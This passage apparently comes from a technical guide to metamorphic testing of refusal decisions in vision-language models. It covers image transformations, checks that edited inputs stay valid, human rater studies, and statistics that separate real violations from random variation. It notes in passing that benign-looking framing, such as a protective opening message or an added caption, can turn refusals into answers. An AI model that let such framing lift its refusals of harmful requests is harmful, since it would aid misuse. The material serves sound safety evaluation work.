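The relation does not flag a model that answers the original request and refuses the follow-up, even though the model should have refused both. For harmless requests, the relation should forbid this change from answering to refusing, once the tester has checked that the two pictures are harmless in combination.

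The relation fails when the added content gives the request a legitimate purpose. A leaflet shown on a newspaper page can be the subject of a report, and one shown in a moderator's form can be evidence for deciding which rule it breaks. A hospital chart around a photograph of an injury can explain why someone wants a detailed description that a model might otherwise refuse. In each case, the policy may permit more than it would for the image alone. The conversations in MTMCS-Bench support this objection, since the same questions become acceptable after a protective opening message.

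A frame of this kind adds a fact that the decision depends on under the policy, so it does not count as unrelated content. The precondition is therefore not met, and the model has not violated anything by answering.

That reply would be circular if testers called content "related" whenever a model changed its decision. They need to decide whether the content is related before they see any responses. Annotators can use the policy, the request and the added content to judge whether the content supplies a purpose, an audience, a place or another fact that the policy treats as relevant. If it does, testers should exclude the pair from the one-way test, whatever the model later does.

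The precondition narrows the relation, because real screenshots often include captions, names and messages, and many of them will fail it. A sunset or a bowl of fruit will pass, but such pictures are less typical of what people send. However, some policies prohibit certain kinds of help whatever the purpose. A frame cannot remove the reason to refuse those requests, so the one-way relation holds for them even when the frame is a newspaper page. For other requests, testers may disagree about how much weight an unverified caption deserves. Further tests cannot resolve that disagreement, so the policy has to specify the weight.

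### Inserting content without artefacts

A pasted picture can also affect a model through visible edges, blur or an implausible size, and a tester could mistake this for an effect of the picture's content. Research on object detectors, which find and name the objects in an image, offers some precautions. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) used a tool named MetaOD to test eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The tool pastes an extra object into a photograph, deletes that object from the detector's output and checks that the rest matches the output for the original photograph. For instance, a bird pasted near an elephant should not stop the detector from finding the elephant.

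MetaOD cuts its objects out of real photographs and discards the smallest 90%, because small cut-outs tend to be incomplete or low-resolution. For each photograph, it picks an object to insert that looks similar to those of the same kind already in the scene and scales it to their average size. It does not rotate or blur the inserted object or let it cover an existing one.

Of 292,206 images made in this way, 38,345 (13.1%) caused errors, with rates from 10.5% to 15.6% for the individual detectors. Some of the failures were checked by hand, and in each the detector had missed an object or reported one that was not there. In a pilot study, objects pasted close to existing ones caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for objects in random places. The main test used the close positions and, when an object caused an error, moved it towards the middle of the scene to look for more. Because the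 test searched for failures, the 13.1% probably overstates the effect of an object in an arbitrary place.

It is also unclear how natural the images looked. Wang and Su compared the edges in each picture before and after the insertion and found an overlap of 98% to 99%, while two unrelated photographs overlapped by less than 50%. But adding one object leaves most of the edges in a picture unchanged, so an implausible insertion, such as a car on a dining table, might score almost as well.

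Some of these precautions apply directly to refusal tests. The added picture should not cover any of the original, and its sharpness and scale should fit the surroundings. A tester who wants to estimate a rate should fix the positions in advance. MetaOD's way of comparing outputs does not apply, because a detector lists its objects separately while a refusal is a single decision about the whole input. The tester therefore cannot subtract the effect of the added picture afterwards and has to choose an irrelevant one.

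A control can show whether the pasting itself matters. The tester cuts a piece out of the original image and pastes it back in the same place with the same software. If this changes decisions about as often as adding a new object does, the processing is the likely cause of the changes. Removing an object cleanly is harder because, as Wang and Su point out, it leaves a gap that another model must fill with invented scenery.

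### A rule for sorting changes

Once the tester has listed the classes that the policy permits for the source input and the follow-up, each proposed change goes through these questions in order:

1. Does the change make part of the original image or request missing, illegible or ambiguous? If so, there is no relation.
2. Does it leave everything on which the policy bases the decision as it was? If so, use an invariance relation.
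3. Do the permitted classes for the source and the follow-up have nothing in common? If so, use a change relation.
4. Can it add reasons to refuse but not remove any? If so, use a one-way relation that forbids a change from refusal to answer. If it can only remove reasons, forbid a change from answer to refusal.
5. In all other cases, there is no relation.

The change relation comes before the one-way relation because it is stricter and a new danger can satisfy the conditions for both. Two people should sort each change independently, and any change they disagree on should count as having no relation. It also helps to write each relation out in full. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) graded relations written by GPT-4 and considered one complete only if it specified the source test case, how the inputs relate and how the outputs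 should relate.

In the camping stove example, the source photograph shows the stove on open ground, and the user asks whether it is safe to light it there. If the tester adds a grey border, an invariance relation applies. If the tester moves the stove into a closed tent, a change relation applies, because the policy now requires a warning. An unlabelled bottle next to the stove might contain water or fuel, so adding it can only give a reason for more caution, and the one-way relation applies. If the new background is a garage with its door half open and the annotators disagree about whether that is enough ventilation, the tester should leave the pair out.

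## Checking that the changed image still poses the same request

Software can introduce errors when it applies a change that should be harmless. If a tool that should only add a grey border to the photograph of the camping stove also blurs the stove beyond recognition, the model may reasonably respond differently. A violation counts against the model only if the follow-up input is valid, so testers have to check the images as well as the rule that produced them.

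Invalid inputs can cause most of the apparent failures. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) altered texts for small language models to classify. In one test, they deleted the word that most influenced the model's rating of a film review. The rating changed in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after an automatic filter removed texts that had changed in meaning or read unnaturally. Deleting "superb" from "The acting was superb", for example, removes the praise and leaves a broken sentence. When a language model reworded reports of software problems, filtering lowered the same classifier's rate only from 11.08% to 8.48%.

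*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels the system is meant to use. An edited picture of a dog can look artificial and still be valid, because people recognise the animal. However, a valid input can have a different label from its source, as when closing the gaps in a handwritten 3 turns it into a valid 8.

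In an invariance test of refusals, people must still be able to tell what the user wants after the image is changed, and the request and its potential for harm must stay the same. Realism matters mainly when the tester wants to draw conclusions about ordinary use.

Automatic checks can only partly establish whether a changed image still poses the same request. In Riccio and Tonella's study with 220 human assessors, two automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time. These validators measure how closely an image resembles the classifier's training data, which does not show whether its label is still the same. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human assessors, with two for each image.

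### How much change people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base a requirement for image classifiers on human judgment. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's either. To apply this requirement, the researchers need to know how much an image can change before people's decisions change.

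The settings of an image editor are a poor measure of that. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can wash them out. Hu and colleagues therefore use visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visible information in image x survives in the altered version x′. They define the visual change as

Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

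with two exceptions. It is 0 if VIF exceeds 1, which means that the alteration improved the image. It is also 0 if a second measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, is infinite, which means that people cannot see the alteration.

About 2,000 participants then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The eight transformations were frost, defocus blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness change, contrast change and two kinds of colour change. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point where people did significantly worse.

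They estimated two limits for each transformation, one for correctness-preservation and one for prediction-preservation. Correctness-preservation requires the system to be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit as on the originals, so checking it requires the correct label for each image. Prediction-preservation requires the system to give the same output before and after the change, whether or not it is right. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for predictions. For contrast, they were 0.77 and 0.28, so people's individual answers began to change long before their overall accuracy fell.

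Prediction-preservation needs no labels for the test images because it compares the system's output on each changed image with its output on the original. Hu and colleagues calculate how often the two outputs match for the images with the smallest visual changes, and require a rate at least as high over the whole tolerated range. They don't use the originals as the baseline because an original always matches itself, so the system would need perfect agreement to pass. The limit of the tolerated range still comes from human answers, which someone has to collect for each task, type of image and transformation.

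A small example in the paper shows that a classifier can meet one requirement and fail the other. The classifier is right about one of three photographs and two of their six brightened or darkened versions. Its accuracy is one third in both cases, so it preserves correctness. But it keeps its prediction for only five of the six versions, compared with all three of the least altered ones, so it does not preserve predictions.

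An invariance test of refusals is closest to prediction-preservation. The barely altered images serve as a baseline, much like disagreement between repeated runs on the same input, but they are more lenient. If a tiny alteration already changes a model's decision, that sensitivity is included in the baseline, so the test won't count it as a fault. Running the identical input twice avoids this.

The limits themselves cannot be reused for testing refusals, because recognising a car takes much less detail than reading a dose on a medicine label. Even for cars, the frost limit for correctness fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a collection of smaller, blurrier images.

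*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 transformations and 7,718 participants. Some groups of transformations, such as the different types of noise, had similar effects on people but different effects on neural networks. A tester might therefore use one human limit for several types of noise, but would still need to test the model on each type.

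The measure suits blur, noise and brightness because VIF treats a change as a local weakening of the signal plus added noise. VIF compares the two images place by place, so moving a photograph across a canvas can produce a large Δ even though people see the same photograph. Painting out the word "not" on a warning sign changes very few pixels but can reverse the meaning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that VIF covers only pixel-level changes and that geometric ones need another measure. VIF is also a poor check on a new background, because the number of changed pixels does not show whether the setting matters.

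### A human study for position and background

For these changes, the tester can ask people directly. Raters see the source and the follow-up side by side, with the request and the relevant part of the policy, and answer three questions:

1. Can you tell what the user is asking for in both versions?
2. Is it the same request?
3. Would a full answer be equally harmful in both?

The raters should not see the model's responses or know which image is the source. Some pairs should be identical, to show how often raters report a difference that isn't there, and some should contain a deliberate error, such as a caption moved to the wrong mushroom.

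In a side-by-side comparison, a rater who has just read a notice in the original image may think the blurred version is legible too. A second group of raters should therefore see only the follow-up image, as MTTM's raters did, and write down what it shows. The results should be reported separately for each relation, unlike the published scores for OASIS.

If raters find no invalid pairs in a random sample of 100, the true share could still be about 3%. Invalid pairs are likely to be more common among the violations, so raters should check every violation if there are few enough.

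The tester then has to remove invalid pairs from both the numerator and the denominator of the violation rate. Suppose 40 of 500 pairs (8%) break a relation. Raters judge ten of the 40 invalid, and a sample suggests that 5% of the other 460 pairs, or 23, are invalid too. The corrected rate is 30 out of 467, or 6.4%. Removing only the ten invalid violations and still dividing by 500 would slightly understate the rate.

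An automatic filter can reduce the work, but it also needs checking. People who examined a sample of Chen and Besenk's texts agreed that 94.7% of those that passed the filter for meaning had kept their label, but they thought the same of 66 of the 108 texts it rejected. Such a filter is useful for confirming failures, but the rejected texts may include the cases that are hardest for the model.

### How driving tests filter invalid scenes

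*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for testing driving software, uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations, such as that a car approaching a junction should slow down if a red light appears. An image editor then adds the light to real footage. The tool keeps the edited footage only if the type of road is unchanged, the parts of the relation are consistent with one another, and the intended edit is visible.

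Only 40.7% of the follow-ups based on German footage and 47.9% of those based on California footage passed all three checks. The third check was the main obstacle, because about half of the edits did not show up as intended. Relations written by experts had the same problem, with 50.4% and 38.8% of follow-ups passing, so better relations alone would not have solved it.

Fifteen licensed drivers then rated 118 of the pairs that had passed. They rated 64.5% above neutral for realism and consistency with the original footage, but their agreement was only modest (a kappa of 0.27). One complaint was that the editor had removed trees to make room for pedestrians. Liang and colleagues consider this harmless because the trees did not matter to the test. Someone testing refusals could dismiss a missing object for a similar reason only after checking that the object doesn't affect what the policy requires.

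The drivers also judged whether the software's behaviour was reasonable, and agreed with the tool on 66.2% of the pairs. In 14.8% the tool reported a violation where the drivers saw none, and in 19% the drivers saw a violation that the tool did not report. About a third of the reported violations were false alarms in the drivers' view, even though every scene had passed the filters.

Some of the disagreement was about the relation, not the image. When snow appeared and the car kept its speed, the tool reported a violation, but the drivers thought the speed was safe. Other relations needed a precondition, since a car already below the limit doesn't need to slow down for a new speed-limit sign. Liang and colleagues therefore choose only footage to which the relation applies.

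*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests systems in which vehicles share their laser scans to detect objects that one of them cannot see. Its tool, V2XGen, adds a car only where it would stand on the road, overlap nothing and be less than 90% hidden from at least one of the cooperating vehicles. The tool then runs detectors that each use one vehicle's scan, and discards the scene if none finds the changed object.

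This last check makes it likely that the object can be detected, so if the shared system misses it, the error is probably the system's. But the check may also discard valid scenes that are hard for all the detectors, including scenes that people would find easy. For refusals, a tester could use a separate model to read the follow-up images, and send those it fails on to human raters instead of discarding them.

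### The recognition control

Human raters can show that people can read an image, but the model may still misread it. To check for this, the tester asks the model, in a separate conversation, to transcribe or describe the content on which the decision depends. The tester runs this recognition control on both the original and the changed image and scores the answers against a list of facts written beforehand.

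The question should not reveal the answer. For the frayed lifting sling, "Describe the condition of the sling" is better than "Is the sling frayed?", because a model might say yes to the second without noticing the damage. Descriptions also vary between runs, and a single omission may be chance, so the tester should repeat the control several times for each version.

If the model recognises the relevant content in the source, there are four possible results for the follow-up.

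| Recognition in the follow-up | Decision kept | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The relation holds, although both decisions may be wrong | The change probably affected the safety decision and not recognition |
| Lost | The model may be deciding from the text of the request or a general impression of the image | Misreading is the likely cause, if people can read the follow-up; otherwise the pair is invalid |

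If the model no longer recognizes the content of a changed image and its decision changes, this still matters to users. If people can read the image, the complete system has a fault, but training the model to refuse more consistently would probably not fix it. If the model no longer recognizes the content but keeps its decision, the problem is easy to overlook because the test passes. For example, a model that refuses whenever the request contains a certain word would pass however badly it read the images.

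The control is not conclusive even when the model still recognizes what the changed image shows, because describing an image is a different task from answering a request about it. A model told to look at the sling may notice damage that it misses when asked only how to lift a load.

If the model refuses to describe the content, the control is inconclusive. The model may have recognised the material and declined to repeat it, or reacted to a vague impression. These cases should be counted separately. Suppose that, in 40 violations, a model identifies the content of the follow-up in 22, fails to identify it in 12 and refuses to describe it in six. The model then recognised the content in at least 22 of the violations and at most 28.

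When the model refuses, a harmless stand-in can help check whether the text was legible. The tester replaces the text of a violent group's leaflet with a notice about a village fair, in the same font, size and layout, and applies the same transformation. If the model transcribes the notice correctly, the leaflet's text was probably legible too. This does not show that the model understood the leaflet. But if the model describes one version of the leaflet and refuses to describe the other, it has broken an invariance relation for description requests, which is itself a finding.

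### When valid changes become invalid together

Each transformation has a precondition, and one transformation can break the precondition of the next. For example, shrinking a photograph and enlarging its canvas can each leave the text legible but together make it too small to read. A banner along the bottom of the canvas covers only empty space unless an earlier step moved the photograph there. The tester therefore has to check each precondition on the image produced by the previous step.

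Combining changes can also weaken the relation. The model should make the same decision after a grey border is added, but it may be more cautious after an unlabelled bottle is added beside the stove, so it may also be more cautious when both are added. If one change can only add reasons to refuse and another can only remove them, combining them usually leaves no relation to test.

Combining changes also tends to make test data less realistic. Guo and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the features a neural network extracts from their scenes and from real ones. The average distance rose from 186.6 after one transformation to 232.2 after three on one dataset, and from 24.7 to 65.6 on another.

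Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of image changes in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*. Their tool, MetaVLM, applies up to six changes to underwater photographs: rotation by at most five degrees, scaling, contrast adjustment, a slight loss of resolution, a slant and a small sideways shift. They tested two older open models, BLIP, which listed and counted the objects in a picture, and CLIP, which gave a confidence score for each category of object.

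With randomly chosen changes, BLIP's counts differed in 37.8% of cases after one change and in 58.8% after all six. Not all of the increase can be attributed to the model's weakness, since Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that combining all six changes significantly alters what the image means. Even a single change may sometimes have been invalid, because the count should change if scaling or shifting pushes an object out of the picture.

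MetaVLM also uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most successful combinations of changes, to find small changes with large effects. For BLIP, about three-quarters of the solutions it found used only one change, and 92.8% of those broke the relation. Because the search was looking for such failures, the 92.8% does not estimate how common they are.

The changes that produced the most violations differed between the models. Scaling alone produced 38.1% of the violations the search found for BLIP, while the top combinations for CLIP included both scaling and contrast adjustment. The tool always applied the changes in the same order, so the results do not show whether a different order would have affected the outcome.

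### Choosing a small set of relations

Testers rarely have the resources to run every relation on every request. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) searched 240 relations for small groups that reveal many failures in text models while using few input and output tokens.

The search scores each relation by multiplying its failure rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts, to avoid favouring texts damaged beyond recognition. In the paper's example, a relation with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11 scores 0.07.

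A few simple changes dominated the results, including replacing letters with digits, adding a random word and substituting synonyms. Combinations of changes made up only about a third of the relations that the guided searches selected, although they vastly outnumber single changes. Some combinations mixed edits that preserve the meaning with edits that change it, so Hyun and colleagues had to estimate from the similarity of the texts whether the output should stay the same.

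Similarity would be a risky guide for refusals, as the warning sign without its "not" shows. The share of violations that human raters accept as valid is a better weight. It also helps to count how many failures each relation adds to those already found. Suppose a pilot with 100 requests gives these results:

| Relation | Violations | Valid violations | Valid violations that the border test missed |
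|---|---|---|---|
| Grey border | 8 | 7 | – |
| New background | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Small shift | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The border comes first because it has the most valid violations, although the new background has the most violations overall. The background comes second because it adds four failures, whereas the shift mostly repeats the border's failures. If checking backgrounds takes much more of the raters' time, the shift may be the better choice.

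Testers should start with single changes and combine two only if they often occur together in practice, as when a screenshot both shrinks a photograph and surrounds it with other content. Each combination then needs its own human check.

The best relations differ between models, so a comparison of several models should use the same set for all of them, chosen from a pilot that includes every model. The tester should measure the final violation rates on new requests, because relations that did well in the pilot may have done so partly by chance. To estimate how a model treats ordinary users, the tester should choose changes by how often people make them, even if some reveal no failures in the pilot.

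## Detecting violations without labels

Once the pairs are valid, the tester can run them and count the violations. Interpreting the count takes care because a model's decisions also vary by chance, and without labels the tester can't tell which of two conflicting decisions is wrong.

A hypothetical test has 400 requests, each about a different photograph. Each follow-up input adds a grey border to the photograph. An invariance relation applies to every pair, and the judge uses two classes.

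| | Follow-up: refusal | Follow-up: answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: refusal | 204 | 36 | 240 |
| Source: answer | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 216 | 184 | 400 |

The model changes from refusal to answer in 36 of the 400 pairs and from answer to refusal in 12, so the violation rate is 48 / 400 = 12%. The refusal rate falls by only 6 points, from 60% to 54%, because the changes in opposite directions partly cancel.

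### From source inputs to a report

Zheng and colleagues divide metamorphic testing into four phases: choosing source inputs, transforming them, running the program and checking the relation. A refusal test also needs repeated runs and an analysis planned in advance. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw the source inputs at random from a defined pool of requests and images.
2. Write down the relation for each pair, its precondition, the classes that the policy permits, the tolerance and the statistical test.
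3. Make the follow-up inputs and remove invalid pairs.
4. Run every source and every follow-up at least twice, each time in a new conversation, with all the runs in random order.
5. Have the judge classify the responses without knowing which image they came from.
6. Count the violations in each direction and the repeat disagreement between runs on identical inputs.
7. Report the counts for each relation with confidence intervals, along with the number of invalid pairs and missing responses.

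Drawing requests at random lets the tester generalise from the results. If the tester picks them by hand, the violation rate describes only those requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions.

The random order in step 4 helps keep changes in the service from biasing the comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changed the behaviour of two small open models. Results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about three percentage points between server instances. If a tester ran all the sources on one server and all the follow-ups on another, a difference like this could look like an effect of the border.

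A full record of every pair is worth keeping. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that saves both inputs, both outputs, whether the relation held and whether the pair met the relation's restrictions. For refusals, the record should also include the model version, the settings, the time of each run and the judge's label.

### What a disagreement proves

Suppose a request has n valid variants that all call for the same decision. If the correct decision is d and the model makes it k_d times, then n − k_d of its decisions are wrong. The tester doesn't know d, but k_d cannot be larger than the biggest group of matching decisions. The number of wrong decisions is therefore at least

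n − max k_d,

where the maximum is over all the classes.

For example, if a model refuses four of seven variants, gives a safe completion for two and answers one, at least three of the seven decisions are wrong. If the policy requires an answer, six are wrong. The majority decision may be wrong, so the test does not show which decisions are wrong.

If the two decisions in a pair disagree, at least one is wrong. The 48 violations in the example therefore mean that at least 48 of the 800 decisions (6%) are wrong, provided the judge labelled the responses correctly. The true number could be much higher, since the model may have made the same mistake on both inputs in some of the other 352 pairs.

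This count is valid only if each pair has its own run of the source. If four follow-ups share one source run, and the source decision differs from all four of theirs, the tester will record four violations, but the formula with n = 5 gives a minimum of one wrong decision.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the same reasoning to questions for which correct labels don't exist or are beyond human ability. Their checks have the form

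P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If the inputs satisfy condition P, the correct outputs must satisfy condition Q, so a model whose outputs violate Q is wrong about at least one input. In one test, the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image. In another, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it denied bail but then granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. These decisions violate a one-way relation similar to the rule that adding a picture must not turn a refusal into an answer.

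Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that have no exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will find fewer errors. Rules about refusals have an exception because the policy may permit either a refusal or an answer to a borderline request. A pair with one of each then contains no wrong decision. The minimum number of errors for such a request is the number of decisions outside the permitted classes, which may be zero.

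Suppose annotators marked 100 of the 400 requests as borderline before the test, and 20 of the 48 violations involve those requests. These 20 are still inconsistencies, but they don't prove any errors. The other 28 prove that at least 28 of the 600 decisions on the remaining requests are wrong.

### Subtracting the model's own variation

A model can disagree with itself even when nothing in the input changes. Let p be the probability that it refuses the source and p′ the probability that it refuses the follow-up. If the runs are independent, the probability that the two decisions differ is

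V = p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p).

With p = p′ = 0.9, this gives 0.09 + 0.09 = 18% of pairs breaking the relation, even though the transformation has no effect. If the policy requires a refusal, the model still makes the wrong decision one time in ten, with or without the border, so the violations are not evidence that it handles borders badly.

Repeated runs show how much of V is due to chance. Two runs of the source differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the follow-up with probability 2p′(1 − p′). The mean of the two is

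R = p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′).

Subtracting R from V gives

V − R = (p + p′ − 2pp′) − (p − p² + p′ − p′²) = p² − 2pp′ + p′² = (p − p′)².

The excess V − R is therefore zero when the transformation leaves the probability of refusal unchanged, and positive when it changes that probability in either direction. For example, if p = p′ = 0.9, V and R are both 18%. For more than two classes, the excess is half the sum of the squared gaps between the class probabilities, ½ Σ (p_c − p′_c)².

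In the example, suppose the mean repeat disagreement is 5%. The excess is then 12% − 5% = 7%. Over many requests, the excess is the average squared gap between p and p′, so the root-mean-square gap is √0.07, or about 0.26. An excess of 7% could mean that the border changes the probability of refusal by about 0.26 for every request, or that it completely reverses the decision for 7% of requests and has no effect on the others. Only more runs per request could distinguish these cases.

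Random mistakes by the judge increase V and R alike, so the subtraction also removes the false violations those mistakes cause, as long as the judge is equally accurate on both versions.

A one-way relation needs a different baseline, because only one direction counts. The tester compares how often a refusal of the source becomes an answer to the follow-up with how often it becomes an answer when the source is simply run again:

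p(1 − p′) − p(1 − p) = p(p − p′).

If repeated runs on the sources alone disagree 5% of the time, about 2.5% should change from refusal to answer and another 2.5% from answer to refusal. With the border, 9% of pairs change from refusal to answer and 3% from answer to refusal, so almost all of the excess over the repeat rate comes from refusals that became answers.

Fluri and colleagues ran a similar control when they tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting. The models gave the probability of a future event under several wordings of the same question, and a difference of more than 0.2 counted as a strong violation. By asking the identical question four times instead, the researchers found that chance accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. In the border example, chance accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points, or about 42%.

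A violation that occurs in every run is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be a false alarm. In the repeated language-model tests by Cho and colleagues, 21% of the genuine faults confirmed by hand recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty transformation. An unreadable image can cause the same false alarm in every run, so the images need to be checked even when a violation recurs.

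### How much refusals vary between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests got more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the share was 12.6% to 23.6%.

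Repeat disagreement is lower than these figures because each request had five chances to differ. If one of the five decisions differs from the rest, four of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree. In the most divided case, a split of two, two and one, eight pairs disagree. The repeat disagreement at temperature 0 was therefore between 2% and 10%, and part of it came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

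Other measurements are similar in size. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between runs even without random sampling, and that changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt 100 times per temperature and found that 5.5% of responses were unsafe or otherwise unacceptable at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

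All these tests used text alone, and Larsen's used only small models, so a tester can't adopt one of the figures as a baseline. Newer models also differ greatly in how consistently they answer. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered questionnaires as imaginary respondents, ten times each at a low temperature. On one questionnaire, agreement between repeated answers was about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The task was not about refusals, but it shows that how often one model disagrees with itself is a poor guide to how often another will.

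Decisions also vary more for some kinds of requests than for others. Larsen grouped the requests by keywords and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 decisions matched. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the requests related to copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A pool of borderline requests will therefore tend to show much more variation and many more violations than a pool of blatantly harmful ones.

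Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. The best temperature for the test is the one people will use, because a lower one can turn a trivial difference into a consistent violation. Suppose a model refuses the source with a probability of 0.51 and the follow-up with a probability of 0.49. The excess is only 0.02², or 0.0004. If the model instead always made the more probable decision, it would refuse every source run and answer every follow-up run, and the excess would be 1. This example is simplified, because a response consists of many tokens and the decision may not depend on any single one.

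The formulas above also assume that the runs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the same assumption but warns that shared model state or temporary server conditions can make responses more alike. The results will then look more precise than they are. Spreading the runs over several sessions reduces this risk.

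### A shift and instability are different things

McNemar's exact test is the usual way to check whether a change between paired yes-or-no results is due to chance. It uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the border does not affect the overall refusal rate, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The probability that 48 tosses split at least as unevenly as 36 to 12 is

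2 × [C(48, 0) + C(48, 1) + … + C(48, 12)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0007,

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 48 pairs. This is strong evidence that the border makes the model refuse less often.

Suppose there had been 24 changes in each direction. The violation rate would still be 12%, the excess could still be 7%, and at least 48 decisions would be wrong. But McNemar's test would give p = 1, because the split is even. The test detects a shift in the refusal rate, not instability in individual decisions, so someone who relied on it alone would conclude that the border had no effect.

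The tester can use the repeated runs to test for instability directly. With two runs of each version, every request has four decisions. The tester selects the requests with exactly two refusals. If the border makes no difference, any two of the four runs are equally likely to be the two refusals. Two of the six possible pairs come from the same version, so by chance both refusals should come from the same version for a third of the selected requests.

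Suppose that 34 of the 400 requests have two refusals, and that for 30 of them both refusals come from the same version. Another 32 requests have one decision that differs from the other three, and for the remaining 334 all four decisions match. These counts give the 12% violation rate (averaged over the four ways of pairing a source run with a follow-up run) and the 5% repeat disagreement. By chance, both refusals would come from the same version in about 11 of the 34 requests, and the probability of 30 or more is less than one in a billion. This result would be the same whether the changes favoured one direction or cancelled out.

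Comparing sets of runs in this way is a form of statistical metamorphic testing, which Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed in 2007 for programs with random output. The tester runs the source and the follow-up many times and uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the two sets of outputs satisfy the relation. Guderlei and Mayer's case study was a function in simulation software. In a companion paper, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (2007), they and two colleagues point out that research on testing had focused mostly on deterministic programs.

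Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, used the method on neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training begins with random weights, so the same code and data can produce networks that disagree, and comparing only two of them can't show whether the code has a fault. Rehman and Izurieta instead trained many networks and compared all the results for the source data with all those for the follow-up data. Their seven relations exposed 85.71% of the faults they had deliberately put into the code.

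They decided against fixing the random seed, which would make every run start from the same weights, because parallel calculations can still vary with a fixed seed and the test would no longer match the conditions in which people use the software. Both reasons also apply to refusals. However, a refusal test examines one trained model, so repeated responses from that model are enough, and the results apply only to that version.

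*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to free text. Its method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents the response's meaning, then tests whether changing the prompt alters the responses by more than the model's own variation. It reports the size of the change as well as a p-value. A refusal test should also report both, because with enough requests even a tiny change beyond the model's own variation becomes statistically significant.

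### Setting a tolerance

As with DeepTest's steering angles, the number of violations depends heavily on the tolerance. Leela Chess Zero evaluates positions on a scale from −1 to 1. When Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored positions in ways that could not affect the game, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%.

For refusals, the tester can set a maximum tolerated excess and compare it with the confidence interval. In the example, the excess of 7% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from 4.4% to 9.6%. If the tester tolerates an excess of 2%, the model fails, because the whole interval is above the limit. If the tester tolerates 10%, the model passes. A tolerance of 5% falls inside the interval, so the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more requests. Choosing the tolerance before the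 test prevents the tester from picking one afterwards to get a particular verdict.

Checking a tolerance for individual requests, such as a gap of 0.2 between p and p′, requires far more runs. If a model refuses about half the time, the difference between two refusal rates based on ten runs each has a standard error of 0.22, so a gap of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.07.

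A test that finds nothing should also report how large an effect it could have missed. If no violations occur in 400 pairs, the true violation rate could still be about 0.75%. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval of the difference, so readers can judge whether a change of that size would matter to them.

### Several variants of one photograph

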